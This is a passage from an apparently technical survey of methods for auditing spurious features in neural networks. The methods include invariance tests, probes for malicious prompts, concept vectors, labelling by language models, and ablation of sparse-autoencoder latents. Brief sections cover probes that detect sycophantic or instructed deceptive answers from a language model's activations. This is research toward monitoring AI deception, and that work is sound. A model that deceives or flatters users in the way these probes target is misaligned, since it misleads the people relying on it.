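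Some recent results for IRM are encouraging. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on text representations from DistilBERT, a small language model. A shortcut differed in strength between two training environments and was reversed in the test set. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 7 to 58 percentage points. In one test on book reviews, inserted words matched the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test set. Ordinary training scored 11.7% and IRM 67.2%. However, IRM lost 2 to 12 points on data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked.

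The researchers had designed these environments so that the shortcut would vary. If the environments are identical, IRM has no instability to detect and does the same as ordinary training. Even environments that differ may be too few. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a simple linear model, IRM is guaranteed to recover the right predictor only with more environments than dimensions of unstable information. If scanners, staff and patient mix affected the images in 20 independent ways, an auditor would need at least 21 hospitals. With fewer, the solution relies partly on unstable features. For nonlinear networks, they constructed a predictor that almost satisfies the penalty and looks right in training, but is nearly always wrong once the unstable correlations reverse.

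In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the method's inventors, concedes that the evidence that it was better than ordinary training "was limited". The idea behind the method has lasted better than the algorithm, and auditors can apply the idea to a network without retraining it.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied probes that use a language model's activations to flag malicious prompts. The benchmark pools 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Most of the tests merge two closely related datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can label every prompt in those 11 correctly just by identifying which dataset it came from. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network could similarly use the source hospital to predict pneumonia, though the difference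 in pneumonia rates between hospitals was less extreme.

A probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which trains and tests on different prompts from the same datasets. Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The average gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a reasonable mix of both kinds of prompt, so datasets with only one kind don't explain all of it.

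To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin trained another probe on the latents of a sparse autoencoder and gave each latent j a retention score:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the latent's weight in the probe trained on all datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. The score is the smallest of these ratios, which is the worst case across the left-out datasets.

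We can calculate feature B's retention by hand. Suppose three hospitals contribute 1,000 patients each, half of them sick. Scanner type matches disease for 800 patients in the first hospital and for 500 in each of the others. If we again code everything as +1 or −1 and predict disease from B alone by least squares, B's weight is the average of 0.6, 0 and 0, or 0.2. Without the second or third hospital, the weight rises to 0.3, a ratio of 1.5. Without the first, it falls to 0, so B's retention is 0. A's weight is 1 whichever hospital we leave out, so its retention is 1. Fomin's probes use logistic regression on many latents at once, which makes the weights harder to interpret. For instance, a latent's weight can shift to a near-duplicate.

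Fomin classified a latent as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. The number of latents classified as shortcuts depends strongly on this cut-off. For the 50 latents with the largest weights, Fomin compared this classification with a simpler check, the firing ratio, which is how many times more often a latent fires on malicious prompts than on harmless ones.

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
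|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (low retention) | 8 | 6 |
| Stable | 13 | 23 |

Fourteen of the 50 latents were shortcuts by this standard. A firing-ratio check would have missed six of them, because they fire much more often on malicious prompts in the pooled data. One of these kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single dataset. The check would also have cast doubt on 13 stable latents. Some of those may be useful because they fire mostly on harmless prompts, which also gives a low ratio.

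A separate classifier using the latents identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. As with the network that identified hospitals, this result doesn't show how much the malicious-prompt probe relies on information about the source dataset.

Fomin tried to remove information about the dataset from the raw activations by projecting out the 16 directions that best identified it. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets, with one gaining 21.4 points and another losing 34.4. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify malicious prompts. This seems right, but some of the overlap may come from the benchmark and not the network. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious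 or only harmless prompts, so anything that separates the two kinds also helps identify the dataset.

Setting the 14 flagged latents to zero changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other latents compensated, and therefore doesn't claim that the flagged latents cause the gap between 0.996 and 0.912. A latent's low retention score is a reason to distrust an explanation that cites it, but deleting the latent may not make the probe more reliable.

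### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose another test for models that are already trained. It starts by choosing one environment as a reference. In every other environment e, the auditor replaces feature j's value on each example with one drawn at random from the reference environment, leaves the other features alone, and records the average size of the change in the model's output f:

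Sⱼ(e) = E| f(x with xⱼ replaced) − f(x) |

The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) measures how much this sensitivity varies between environments:

NSRⱼ = variance of Sⱼ(e) / (mean of Sⱼ(e))²

Vlontzos and colleagues apply it to a model's inputs, but an auditor could replace the values of latents in the same way.

Suppose a model outputs 2A + 0.5B. The reference hospital scans 20% of its patients on portable machines, and two other hospitals scan 50% and 80%. Half the patients in each hospital are sick. Replacing A changes its value for half the patients in each of the other two hospitals, so its sensitivity is 1.0 in both and its NSR is 0. Replacing B changes its value for 50% of patients in the first and 68% in the second, so its sensitivities are 0.25 and 0.34, and its NSR is 0.002 / 0.087, or 0.023. Doubling B's weight would double both sensitivities and leave the NSR unchanged, so the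 test can detect a spurious feature that the model uses only slightly.

The researchers prove that, for a linear model, NSR is zero for every causal feature and positive for every spurious one, provided that three conditions hold:

- The causal features have the same distribution in every environment, and so does their relationship with the label.
- The averages of the spurious features shift between environments.
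- There are at least three environments, and the others are not all equally far from the reference.

With only two environments, NSR is always zero because a single sensitivity has no variance. It can also fail with three environments if the spurious features shift by +1 in one and −1 in another, because the model is then equally sensitive in both and NSR does not detect the shift.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose we swap the roles in the example, so that 20%, 50% and 80% of patients are sick while half of each hospital's scans are portable. A, the perfect disease detector, now gets an NSR of 0.023 and looks spurious, while B, the scanner detector, gets 0 and looks legitimate. Real hospitals can differ this much, as Mount Sinai and NIH did in their pneumonia rates. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that their method will misjudge causal features in such cases, and recommend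 it for settings where the main differences come from equipment or processing.

The NSR formula doesn't contain the label Y. For a linear model, NSR tests whether a feature's distribution changes between environments, which bears on whether the feature is legitimate only under the method's assumptions. IRM tests whether the feature's relationship with the label changes, so a difference in disease rates between environments wouldn't count against a feature that detects the disease perfectly. Each method can catch shortcuts that the other misses. When the spurious features shifted by 1, −1 and 0 across three environments, with the last as the reference, a score based on IRM's penalty separated causal from spurious features perfectly, while NSR did no better than chance. With shifts of −1, 1 and 1, NSR separated them perfectly and the IRM score had an AUC of 0.87.

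NSR is more likely to miss mixed features than purely spurious ones. The researchers say that a feature with equal parts causal and spurious signal would have a sixteenth of the NSR of a purely spurious one, but that figure comes from a formula for features that are almost entirely causal. Over a wider range, they measured a gentler decline in NSR, which implies about a sixth. That could still put a mixed feature below the cut-off.

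The results on real data are weak. One test used bicycle-hire records with 12 features, eight of which the researchers counted as causal. On average, 75% of the seven features that the best versions ranked as most causal were among those eight, compared with 67% for choosing at random. Temperature, one of the eight, differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments, which breaks the first condition. On a wine dataset, the best result was 57%, compared with 55% for choosing at random.

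### Shortcuts that every dataset shares

If the other two hospitals had the same link between scanner and disease as the first, B's weight would be 0.6 whichever hospital we left out. Its retention would be 1, and neither IRM nor NSR would flag it. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls such features "spurious invariant features" and adds a second step to IRM to filter them out. The chest drains that Fel and colleagues studied could be a real example, since a latent that detects drains might predict a collapsed lung in many hospitals.

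More datasets help only if they differ in the right way. Data from ten hospitals with the same policy on portable scanners is no more informative about B than data from one. Lopez-Paz stresses that a relationship can be invariant under some changes and not others, and cites the philosopher Federica Russo's remark that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments. These tests don't require measuring the nuisance factor for each patient, but someone must still know enough about likely nuisance factors to find datasets in which they vary.

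### Legitimate features that look unstable

A good feature can look unstable when the disease is more common in one dataset than in another. Suppose a feature fires for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in every dataset. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, 82% of the patients it fires for are sick. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, only 10% are. The feature responds to the disease the same way in both datasets, but it fails IRM's condition. Grunenwald and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping class proportions fixed.

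A feature can also be legitimate but useful in only one dataset. If one hospital treats a rare form of the disease, a latent that detects it will lose all its weight when we leave that hospital out, and its retention will be 0, the same as B's. This ambiguity affects Fomin's results. Six of the 14 flagged latents come from one dataset, which consists entirely of attempts to obtain a password. If the latents detect those attempts, they are legitimate. But every prompt in that dataset also includes the same fixed instructions to the model, and latents that detect the instructions would be shortcuts. Retention can't distinguish these explanations, so an auditor would have to look at what activates each latent. Training methods that require stability can also discard minor but genuine features, a tendency *DivIL* (2025) calls "over-invariance".

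A probe can fail on new datasets even when the network has a direction that works on all of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes that detect falsehoods from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, but those trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on five other types of true and false statement. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the network did have a direction that worked for them all. Training only on sycophantic lies had led the probes to a different direction.

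## Labelling features by the concepts they represent

To find out whether a latent that depends on one dataset is legitimate, somebody has to look at what activates it. Many auditors start by collecting the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, then work out what those inputs have in common and judge whether that is related to the task.

### Human judgements of neurons and components

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, paid crowd workers to judge neurons in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. This was an earlier, smaller version of the study with 5,000 labelled pairs. For each of 232 classes, they averaged each neuron's value over the images that the network assigned to the class, multiplied the average by the neuron's weight in the prediction layer, and kept the five neurons with the largest results.

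For each neuron, workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and altered versions of the images that activated the neuron even more. The altered versions helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Five workers voted on each neuron, as in the later study, and the majority labelled 1,000 of the 1,160 neurons core and 160 spurious. Ninety-three classes had at least one spurious neuron, and all five neurons were spurious for space bar, miniskirt and seat belt.

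In a follow-up task, workers compared each spurious neuron's heatmaps for the images that activated it most with its heatmaps for images that activated it less. For 152 of the 160 neurons (95%), a majority agreed that both sets highlighted the same thing. This figure measures only whether each neuron responded consistently, not whether workers agreed that it was spurious.

The labels also depended on how the researchers worded the question. They first defined a spurious attribute as one that you could remove without changing what the object is. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because people can recognise a dog without seeing its limbs. The final version counted an attribute as core if it was part of the object's definition, which makes limbs core.

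If we ran this study in the invented hospital, with a network that diagnoses everyone correctly, workers would see only images the network classified as diseased. Features B and C fire for the same 400 of those patients, so workers could see the same X-rays for both. Only the heatmaps and altered images could distinguish the two features, but a portable machine's contrast affects the whole image, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach might miss spurious signals that have no particular location.

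Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, examined combinations of neurons instead. For each class k, they multiplied every neuron's value by its weight for that class, which gives a list of numbers that add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then ran a principal component analysis on the class's training images to find the directions along which these lists vary most. The class score becomes

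f_k(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

where αₗ(x) is the contribution of component l on image x. For hummingbirds, the second component represented a bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training images.

One researcher looked at ten components for each class and marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- An artificial image that maximised the component mainly showed something other than the class object.
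- The five training images with the highest contributions consistently showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps fell mostly outside the class object.

One person took about 13 hours to label all 1,000 classes and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person reviewed those and rejected 15, leaving 322 components in 230 classes. This review could remove false alarms but not find spurious components that the first person had missed.

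To check the labels, the researchers searched the web for photographs that showed only the spurious object, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas. Four ImageNet models classified the examples in the paper as the missing animal or vehicle. They sometimes classified a feeder with bees on it as a hummingbird, even though ImageNet has a class for bees. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the class on its own. The web images are better evidence than a labeller's opinion because they test what the models do.

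In the hospital example, though, this procedure would handle C badly. Among the 500 sick patients, A is always on, so it doesn't vary, while B and C switch on and off together. If the model used both B and C, a principal component analysis would merge them into one component, which a labeller might reasonably call "portable scanner". Portable scans of healthy patients would play the role of the web photographs. These scans activate B but never C, so a model that relied only on C would pass the check despite missing all 100 sick patients on fixed machines.

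### Concept vectors and their significance test

Researchers now more often label directions or sparse-autoencoder latents than single neurons, and they often use language models or medical experts instead of crowd workers. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use concept vectors rather than single neurons because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts and several neurons can represent the same concept. A concept vector is a direction in activation space meant to represent a concept humans can name, such as "band-aid".

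There are two common ways to find a vector for a concept, and both start with some images that contain the concept and some that don't. An auditor can either train a linear probe to separate the two sets and use its weights as the vector, or subtract the average activation of the second set from that of the first.

Pahde and colleagues start with a few images that contain a known artefact. They find a concept vector h and give every other image the score

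s = h · a(x)

where a(x) is the image's activation vector. An expert then inspects the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels, and the researchers compute a new vector from the corrected set. They repeat these steps as needed, so the expert doesn't have to look through the whole dataset. They applied their methods to skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings.

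They also warn that a network may entangle spurious features with valid ones. For example, it may represent the colour patterns that indicate a dangerous lesion together with natural variation in skin tone. Correcting the image labels may not solve this, because the direction can still respond to both even when every label is right.

A concept vector can also help to estimate whether a concept influences a prediction. For a class score f and a concept vector v, the sensitivity on image x is

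S(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · v

which is positive if a small step along v would raise the class score. The share of images with a positive sensitivity is called the TCAV score, after "testing with concept activation vectors". *Probing the Probes* gives an example with a network that recognises 1,000 classes, of which more than 100 are dog breeds. With a concept vector for "dog", the score was about 70% for the dog breeds and close to 50% for most other classes. It also depended on the layer, and several late layers gave no clear peak for dogs.

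A vector trained on a small set of images could produce a high score by luck, so Been Kim and colleagues, who introduced concept vectors in 2018, proposed a significance test. The auditor trains many vectors for the same concept, each with a different random set of images as negative examples, and calculates a TCAV score for each. The auditor then uses a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 50%, and discards the concept if it doesn't.

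This test protects against an unlucky choice of random images, but not against confounding. Suppose an auditor at the hospital wants a concept vector for disease and subtracts the average activations of healthy patients from those of sick patients. A is on for all of the sick and none of the healthy, B for 80% and 20%, and C for 80% and none. The vector is therefore

v = (1.0, 0.6, 0.8)

for A, B and C. Now suppose the model's prediction depends only on B. A step along v raises B, so the sensitivity is positive for every patient and the TCAV score is 100%. It would stay at 100% in nearly every repetition with other healthy patients, and the test would report a highly significant effect of disease on a model that responds only to the scanner.

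Choosing the examples more carefully would prevent this mistake. If half the patients in each set were scanned on portable machines, the vector would be (1.0, 0, 0.5), and the model's sensitivity to it would be zero. But the auditor would have to know that the scanner mattered, and C would still be part of the vector.

### Misaligned vectors with high accuracy

Many researchers judge a concept vector by its probe's accuracy on new images. To find out what this accuracy is worth, *Probing the Probes* deliberately builds vectors from images that don't contain the concept. It uses ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For horses, the procedure is as follows:

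1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run the probe on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same 200 new images, half of which contain a horse.

The second probe was never trained on a horse. Yet across the 148 objects, misaligned probes like this one were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Guessing would give 50%, so the misaligned probes kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing.

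The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The similarity between the vectors for sink and toilet, two objects that often appear in the same room, was 0.44. Visualisations of the ordinary vector for "car" contained roads and vegetation. Subtracting the part this vector shared with the misaligned one made the roads and vegetation much less prominent.

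These results are strong evidence against relying on accuracy, but they don't show how much of an ordinary vector is spurious. The false positives come from the ordinary probe, so the procedure itself makes the vectors somewhat similar. A false positive for "horse" might also be a cow in a field, which has legs and a coat like a horse's as well as the same setting. The second probe could then learn about the animal's body as well as its surroundings.

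In a second, more direct test of the background's effect, the researchers kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds with random ones. They also measured how much of the evidence for the concept came from the object's area. The table compares the two common kinds of concept vector with vectors trained to match the object's outline.

| Type of concept vector | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence on the object |
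|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

On images edited to have random backgrounds, the accuracy of ordinary probe vectors fell almost to chance. The unnatural look of the edited images could explain some of the drop, but the vectors trained on outlines, in the version that uses position, lost only about 4 points on the same images. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to the ordinary vectors' reliance on backgrounds. The vectors that were most accurate on normal images were not the most accurate on random backgrounds, so choosing a vector by its accuracy on normal images can select the wrong one.

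More examples helped the probes but not the differences of averages. If 99 of 100 images of horses show grass, the one exception hardly changes the average, but a probe can adjust its weights to classify it correctly. The exceptions still have to be in the training set, and they are often the hardest images to find.

### Language models as labellers

People can't inspect every latent in a dictionary of tens of thousands, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Two comparisons with human judgement give some idea of how reliable this is, but neither involved deciding whether a feature was spurious.

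In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a person and a language model separately named 15 categories that a sparse autoencoder had found in another model's reasoning. Eight pairs of names matched exactly, six matched partly and one did not match. For one category, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and the language model wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Both names could describe the same examples, but they would lead an auditor to expect different behaviour on a pure mathematics problem. Language models also graded the categories, and their agreement with people was moderate overall (0.45 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect) but at least 0.80 for well-defined categories. The disagreements were concentrated in the ambiguous categories, which suggests that judgements about mixed features may also be unreliable.

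In a harder test reported in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, independently judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid. After discussing their disagreements, the psychologists accepted 138. The language model accepted 286, including about 75% of the psychologists' choices (103 of 138), but only 36% of the features it accepted had the psychologists' approval. The two agreed on 505 of the 723 features, or 70%, whereas rejecting every feature would have produced 81% agreement with the psychologists. In the researchers' final procedure, a psychologist checks the language model's labels and refers uncertain cases to a panel of three.

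In their study of chest drains, Fel and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to score each of the 120 latents from 0 (clear evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue), with 5 meaning neutral or ambiguous. For each latent, they showed the model the five training X-rays that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, but not how the latent was related to the diagnosis. The model also gave a category, a short description and its confidence.

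The researchers showed the same model the same X-rays with two different prompts. One explained that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data had a drain, and asked for a separate score for how specifically each latent marked a tube. The other described spurious cues only in general terms, without mentioning drains. With the first prompt, the model put 24 latents in the tube category with a tube score of at least 8. With the second, it gave 38 latents a spurious score of at least 8. Only 18 latents were on both lists. The general prompt also told the model to count medical devices as spurious, so the other six tube latents arguably belonged on the second list too. The difference in wording alone may have moved them below the cut-off.

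The selected latents were still useful as a group. Fel and colleagues combined them into eight directions and compared these with the direction obtained from drain annotations. The eight directions captured about 98% of that direction's length, whichever prompt the researchers used.

The researchers left out the 82 latents that scored below 8 on the general prompt, including those in the middle of the scale, so the classifier's improvement provides little evidence about whether those scores were right. They also left out ambiguous images when they ranked X-rays by how strongly the selected latents responded, using the top and bottom 40% within each diagnosis and discarding the middle 20%.

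Leaving out uncertain cases makes sense for finding some clear shortcuts. But the scale isn't suitable for identifying mixed features, because a score of 5 can mean very different things. A latent that detects ribs belongs near 5 because it is neither evidence of a collapsed lung nor a likely shortcut. Feature C might get the same score because it responds to both the disease and the scanner. Separate scores for task content and nuisance content would distinguish them, since the rib latent would score low on both and feature C would score high on both.

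### Combining statistical tests with a final judgement

Spangher and colleagues combine statistical tests with a language model's judgement. Their audit applies to written criteria for judging texts, such as "the joke has a clear reveal", and not directly to latents. It has five stages:

1. Check that the criterion measures something. Discard it if nearly every text gets the same score, and include texts with known answers to test the scoring.
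2. Find out what the scores respond to. For example, shuffle the words of each text and score it again. If a criterion about comic timing still separates popular jokes from unpopular ones, it is probably responding to length or vocabulary.
3. Hold a suspected nuisance factor fixed, and check whether the criterion still predicts the label.
4. Remove differences in how the data was collected. For television sketches, this meant transcribing both the broadcast and the rejected ones with the same software.
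5. Ask a language model whether the criterion measures the quality of the work or the circumstances of its capture, selection or context. A second model settles disagreements.

The researchers argue that another statistical test can't replace the last stage, because "spurious" is not a purely statistical property. In the earlier example of long stories that get more votes, readers might value the extra detail, or the website might display long stories more prominently. The texts, their lengths and their popularity could be the same in both cases, so no calculation using only those three can identify the right explanation.

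A further test, such as comparing stories in equally prominent positions, could help. But each test checks one suspected path between the feature and the label, and its result depends on an assumption.

When Spangher and colleagues tested the audit on jokes, the statistical stages flagged a criterion if it crossed any of several thresholds, such as a fall of more than 0.08 in AUC after holding a suspected factor fixed. The table shows the results for criteria whose status was already on record and for the two that responded to the footnote mark the researchers had planted.

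| Criteria | Number | Flagged by statistical tests | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted footnote mark | 2 | 2 | Spurious |
| Known nuisance criteria | 68 | 6 | Spurious |
| Known quality criteria | 112 | 0 | Quality |

The statistical tests flagged none of the 112 quality criteria as nuisances, which is consistent with an underlying false-positive rate of up to about 3%. But they missed 62 of the 68 nuisance criteria (91%), leaving those for the language model to classify. Passing the tests was therefore very weak evidence that a criterion was legitimate.

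The planted mark shows why several tests are necessary. Its AUC for predicting popularity was 0.70 overall and 0.50 once the researchers held the mark's presence fixed. The shuffling test missed it because the mark had predicted popularity only at the end of a joke, and shuffling moved it elsewhere. A test for suspicious strings of characters also missed an automatic notice that appeared in 85 of 141,644 titles of proposed code changes, but a search for removable text found it. Projects had accepted 19% of the changes with the notice and 86% of the others.

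The language model's success on the 68 nuisance criteria is harder to interpret because the researchers' own audit seems to have labelled them nuisances, and a language model makes the final decision in that audit. Agreeing with those labels is therefore not independent evidence of accuracy. The planted pairs are better evidence, although the researchers designed them to have clear answers. The language model classified all 156 correctly over 39 rounds of searching for new criteria.

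Some of the real nuisance criteria are debatable, such as a pun that "arrives already familiar" for jokes and ungrammatical English for academic papers. A reader who is tired of an old joke is arguably judging its quality, and poor grammar can make a paper harder to understand. The language model can only answer "yes" or "no" to the final question, so it can't answer that a criterion measures both quality and circumstance.

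Applying the audit to a sparse autoencoder would add another source of error. One of the methods Spangher and colleagues use to find criteria selects latents that predict the label, then asks a language model to describe what the most strongly activating texts have in common, and the audit judges only that description. If the language model described feature C as "hazy lung", the audit would correctly rate haze as legitimate but miss C's dependence on the scanner. An auditor could catch this by scoring all 1,000 X-rays for haze and comparing the scores with C's values. The description would fit all 500 sick patients, but C fires for only 400 of them, and the other 100 were all X-rayed on fixed machines.

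## Checking whether the model uses the feature

An accurate description of a feature doesn't show whether the feature affects the model's predictions. To find out, researchers change the feature inside the network and see whether the output changes.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature. For a latent of a sparse autoencoder, it usually works like this:

1. Run the network on an input and record the activation vector x at the chosen layer.
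2. Compute the latent's value fᵢ and subtract its contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from x.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered vector.
4. Compare the result with the normal output, and repeat for many inputs.

Some researchers instead replace x with the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaving out one latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that this should be compared with the full reconstruction. Comparing it with the original x would mix the effect of removing the latent with the effect of reconstruction error.

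Suppose the hospital's model computes a score of 2A + 0.5B and diagnoses disease when the score exceeds 1. Setting A to zero makes it miss all 500 sick patients. Setting B to zero lowers the score by 0.5 for the 500 patients on portable machines but changes no diagnosis. An auditor who counted only changed diagnoses would conclude that the model ignores B, even though B slightly affects the score. The effect also depends on the replacement value, since replacing B with its average of 0.5 moves everyone's score by 0.25. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes such variants as different doses of one intervention.

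Steering forces a feature to a chosen value, often on inputs where it is normally off. Setting B to 1 for patients on fixed machines raises their scores by 0.5 but doesn't change any diagnosis. Setting B to 3 for everyone makes the model diagnose all 500 healthy patients, but B never exceeds 1 on a real X-ray. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because ablation has no strength to tune. Ablation can still create unrealistic activations. Switching C off for a sick patient on a portable machine leaves A and B on without C, which never happens in this hospital.

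### Matched controls

Any large enough change to the activations can disturb the output, so an auditor needs to compare the effect of removing the latent under study with the effect of removing another one. A latent picked at random is too weak a baseline, because it is usually inactive on the given input and removing it then changes nothing.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) pairs each tested latent with a control latent from the same layer that fires on the same prompt and has a direction of nearly the same length. Removing the tested latents changed the model's score for the word each one most promotes by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for the controls. This comparison favours the tested latents, because a control may promote a different word. But removing the tested latents also changed the model's probabilities across its whole vocabulary much more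 than removing the controls did. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removes whole blocks of a vision network and uses artificial controls that disturb the same position by the same amount but are unrelated to what the block computed.

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested whether the latents behind a successful probe also affect behaviour. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". Using a probe for truth from earlier work, they ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

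Removing latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it.

The random sets matched the others only in size, and many of their latents were probably inactive, so the 1% figure is a weak benchmark. The probe-only latents are a better benchmark because they were clearly active. Removing them shifted the probe's own output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared latents. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the probe-only latents and 8.5% for the shared ones.

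### Redundant features

Suppose the hospital's model diagnoses disease if either A or C fires. Removing C changes no diagnoses, because A fires whenever C does. Removing A changes only 100 diagnoses, because C still fires for the 400 sick patients on portable machines. An auditor who tested one feature at a time would conclude that the model ignores C and uses A only for patients on fixed machines. Removing both features makes the model miss all 500 sick patients.

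Language models have similar backups. In one well-studied task, a model has to choose the right name to complete a sentence. Three attention heads, which are components that move information between words, normally supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing them changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. The method finds such backups by measuring the effect of removing each component, first with the main components in place and then without them. In the hospital example, removing C changes no diagnoses while A is in place, but changes 400 once A is gone.

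Compensation can also come from a component that isn't a duplicate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes a head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. If an ablation weakens the prediction, the suppression weakens too, which offsets part of the ablation's effect.

The amount of redundancy can vary greatly between autoencoders. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that each respond to a single word. In 178 of 208 layers, removing these latents lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than controls of similar strength did. In a prediction read directly from the altered layer, the word kept roughly its previous rank for 96–98% of latents in one family of autoencoders, LlamaScope, but for only 62–71% in most of another, GemmaScope. The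 researchers tested the two families on different language models, so the models may explain some of the gap.

If removing one latent has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model ignores what the latent encodes. Removing a group of suspect latents together is a better test, but it can also miss a feature the model uses. This may have happened when Fomin ablated 14 flagged latents and the AUC changed by only 0.1 points.

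### Matching latents that never fire

Researchers often identify a latent by checking whether the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and a known one, such as a probe's, reaches a cut-off. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this practice in a small study of toy models. Bal trained a network to compress 32 artificial features into eight dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the closest latent in a sparse autoencoder, ablated it on inputs that contained only that feature, and steered it on inputs that lacked the feature.

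In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 closest latents (77%) never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a well-trained one, two of 22 (9%) never fired. Bal's abstract describes the 77% as a share of the latents that passed a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.90, but only one of the 17 passed it. The relevant figure is 17%, from a repeat under stricter computing conditions in which three of the 18 latents that passed in the degraded autoencoder never fired. In the well-trained autoencoder, two of 22 again never fired. The 17% is also uncertain, because only about a tenth of the features had passed the cut-off in the degraded autoencoder the first time.

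Steering the five latents from the repeat still moved the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the others on average. In each case, the network had stored two features in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had given them one latent, which fired for only one of the two. Because the comparison ignored sign, the latent looked like a match for both. A signed comparison would have rejected all five false matches, so the result is mainly evidence against using unsigned similarity. It also shows that successful steering doesn't prove that a latent carries the information on real inputs.

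Bal also tried the audit on GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts. Seven passed a lower cut-off of 0.50, and the latent for one of the seven never fired. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but checking whether a latent fires takes almost no compute, and an auditor can do it before any ablation.

### Editing the input

Researchers can also remove a suspected shortcut from the input. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this for text classifiers, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained to judge how one sentence relates to another (natural language inference).

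From unlabeled examples, a language model proposed 625 surface patterns, each a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The researchers tested each pattern's association with the labels on 70% of 5,000 sampled examples, repeated the test on the remaining 30%, and selected ten patterns that passed both times.

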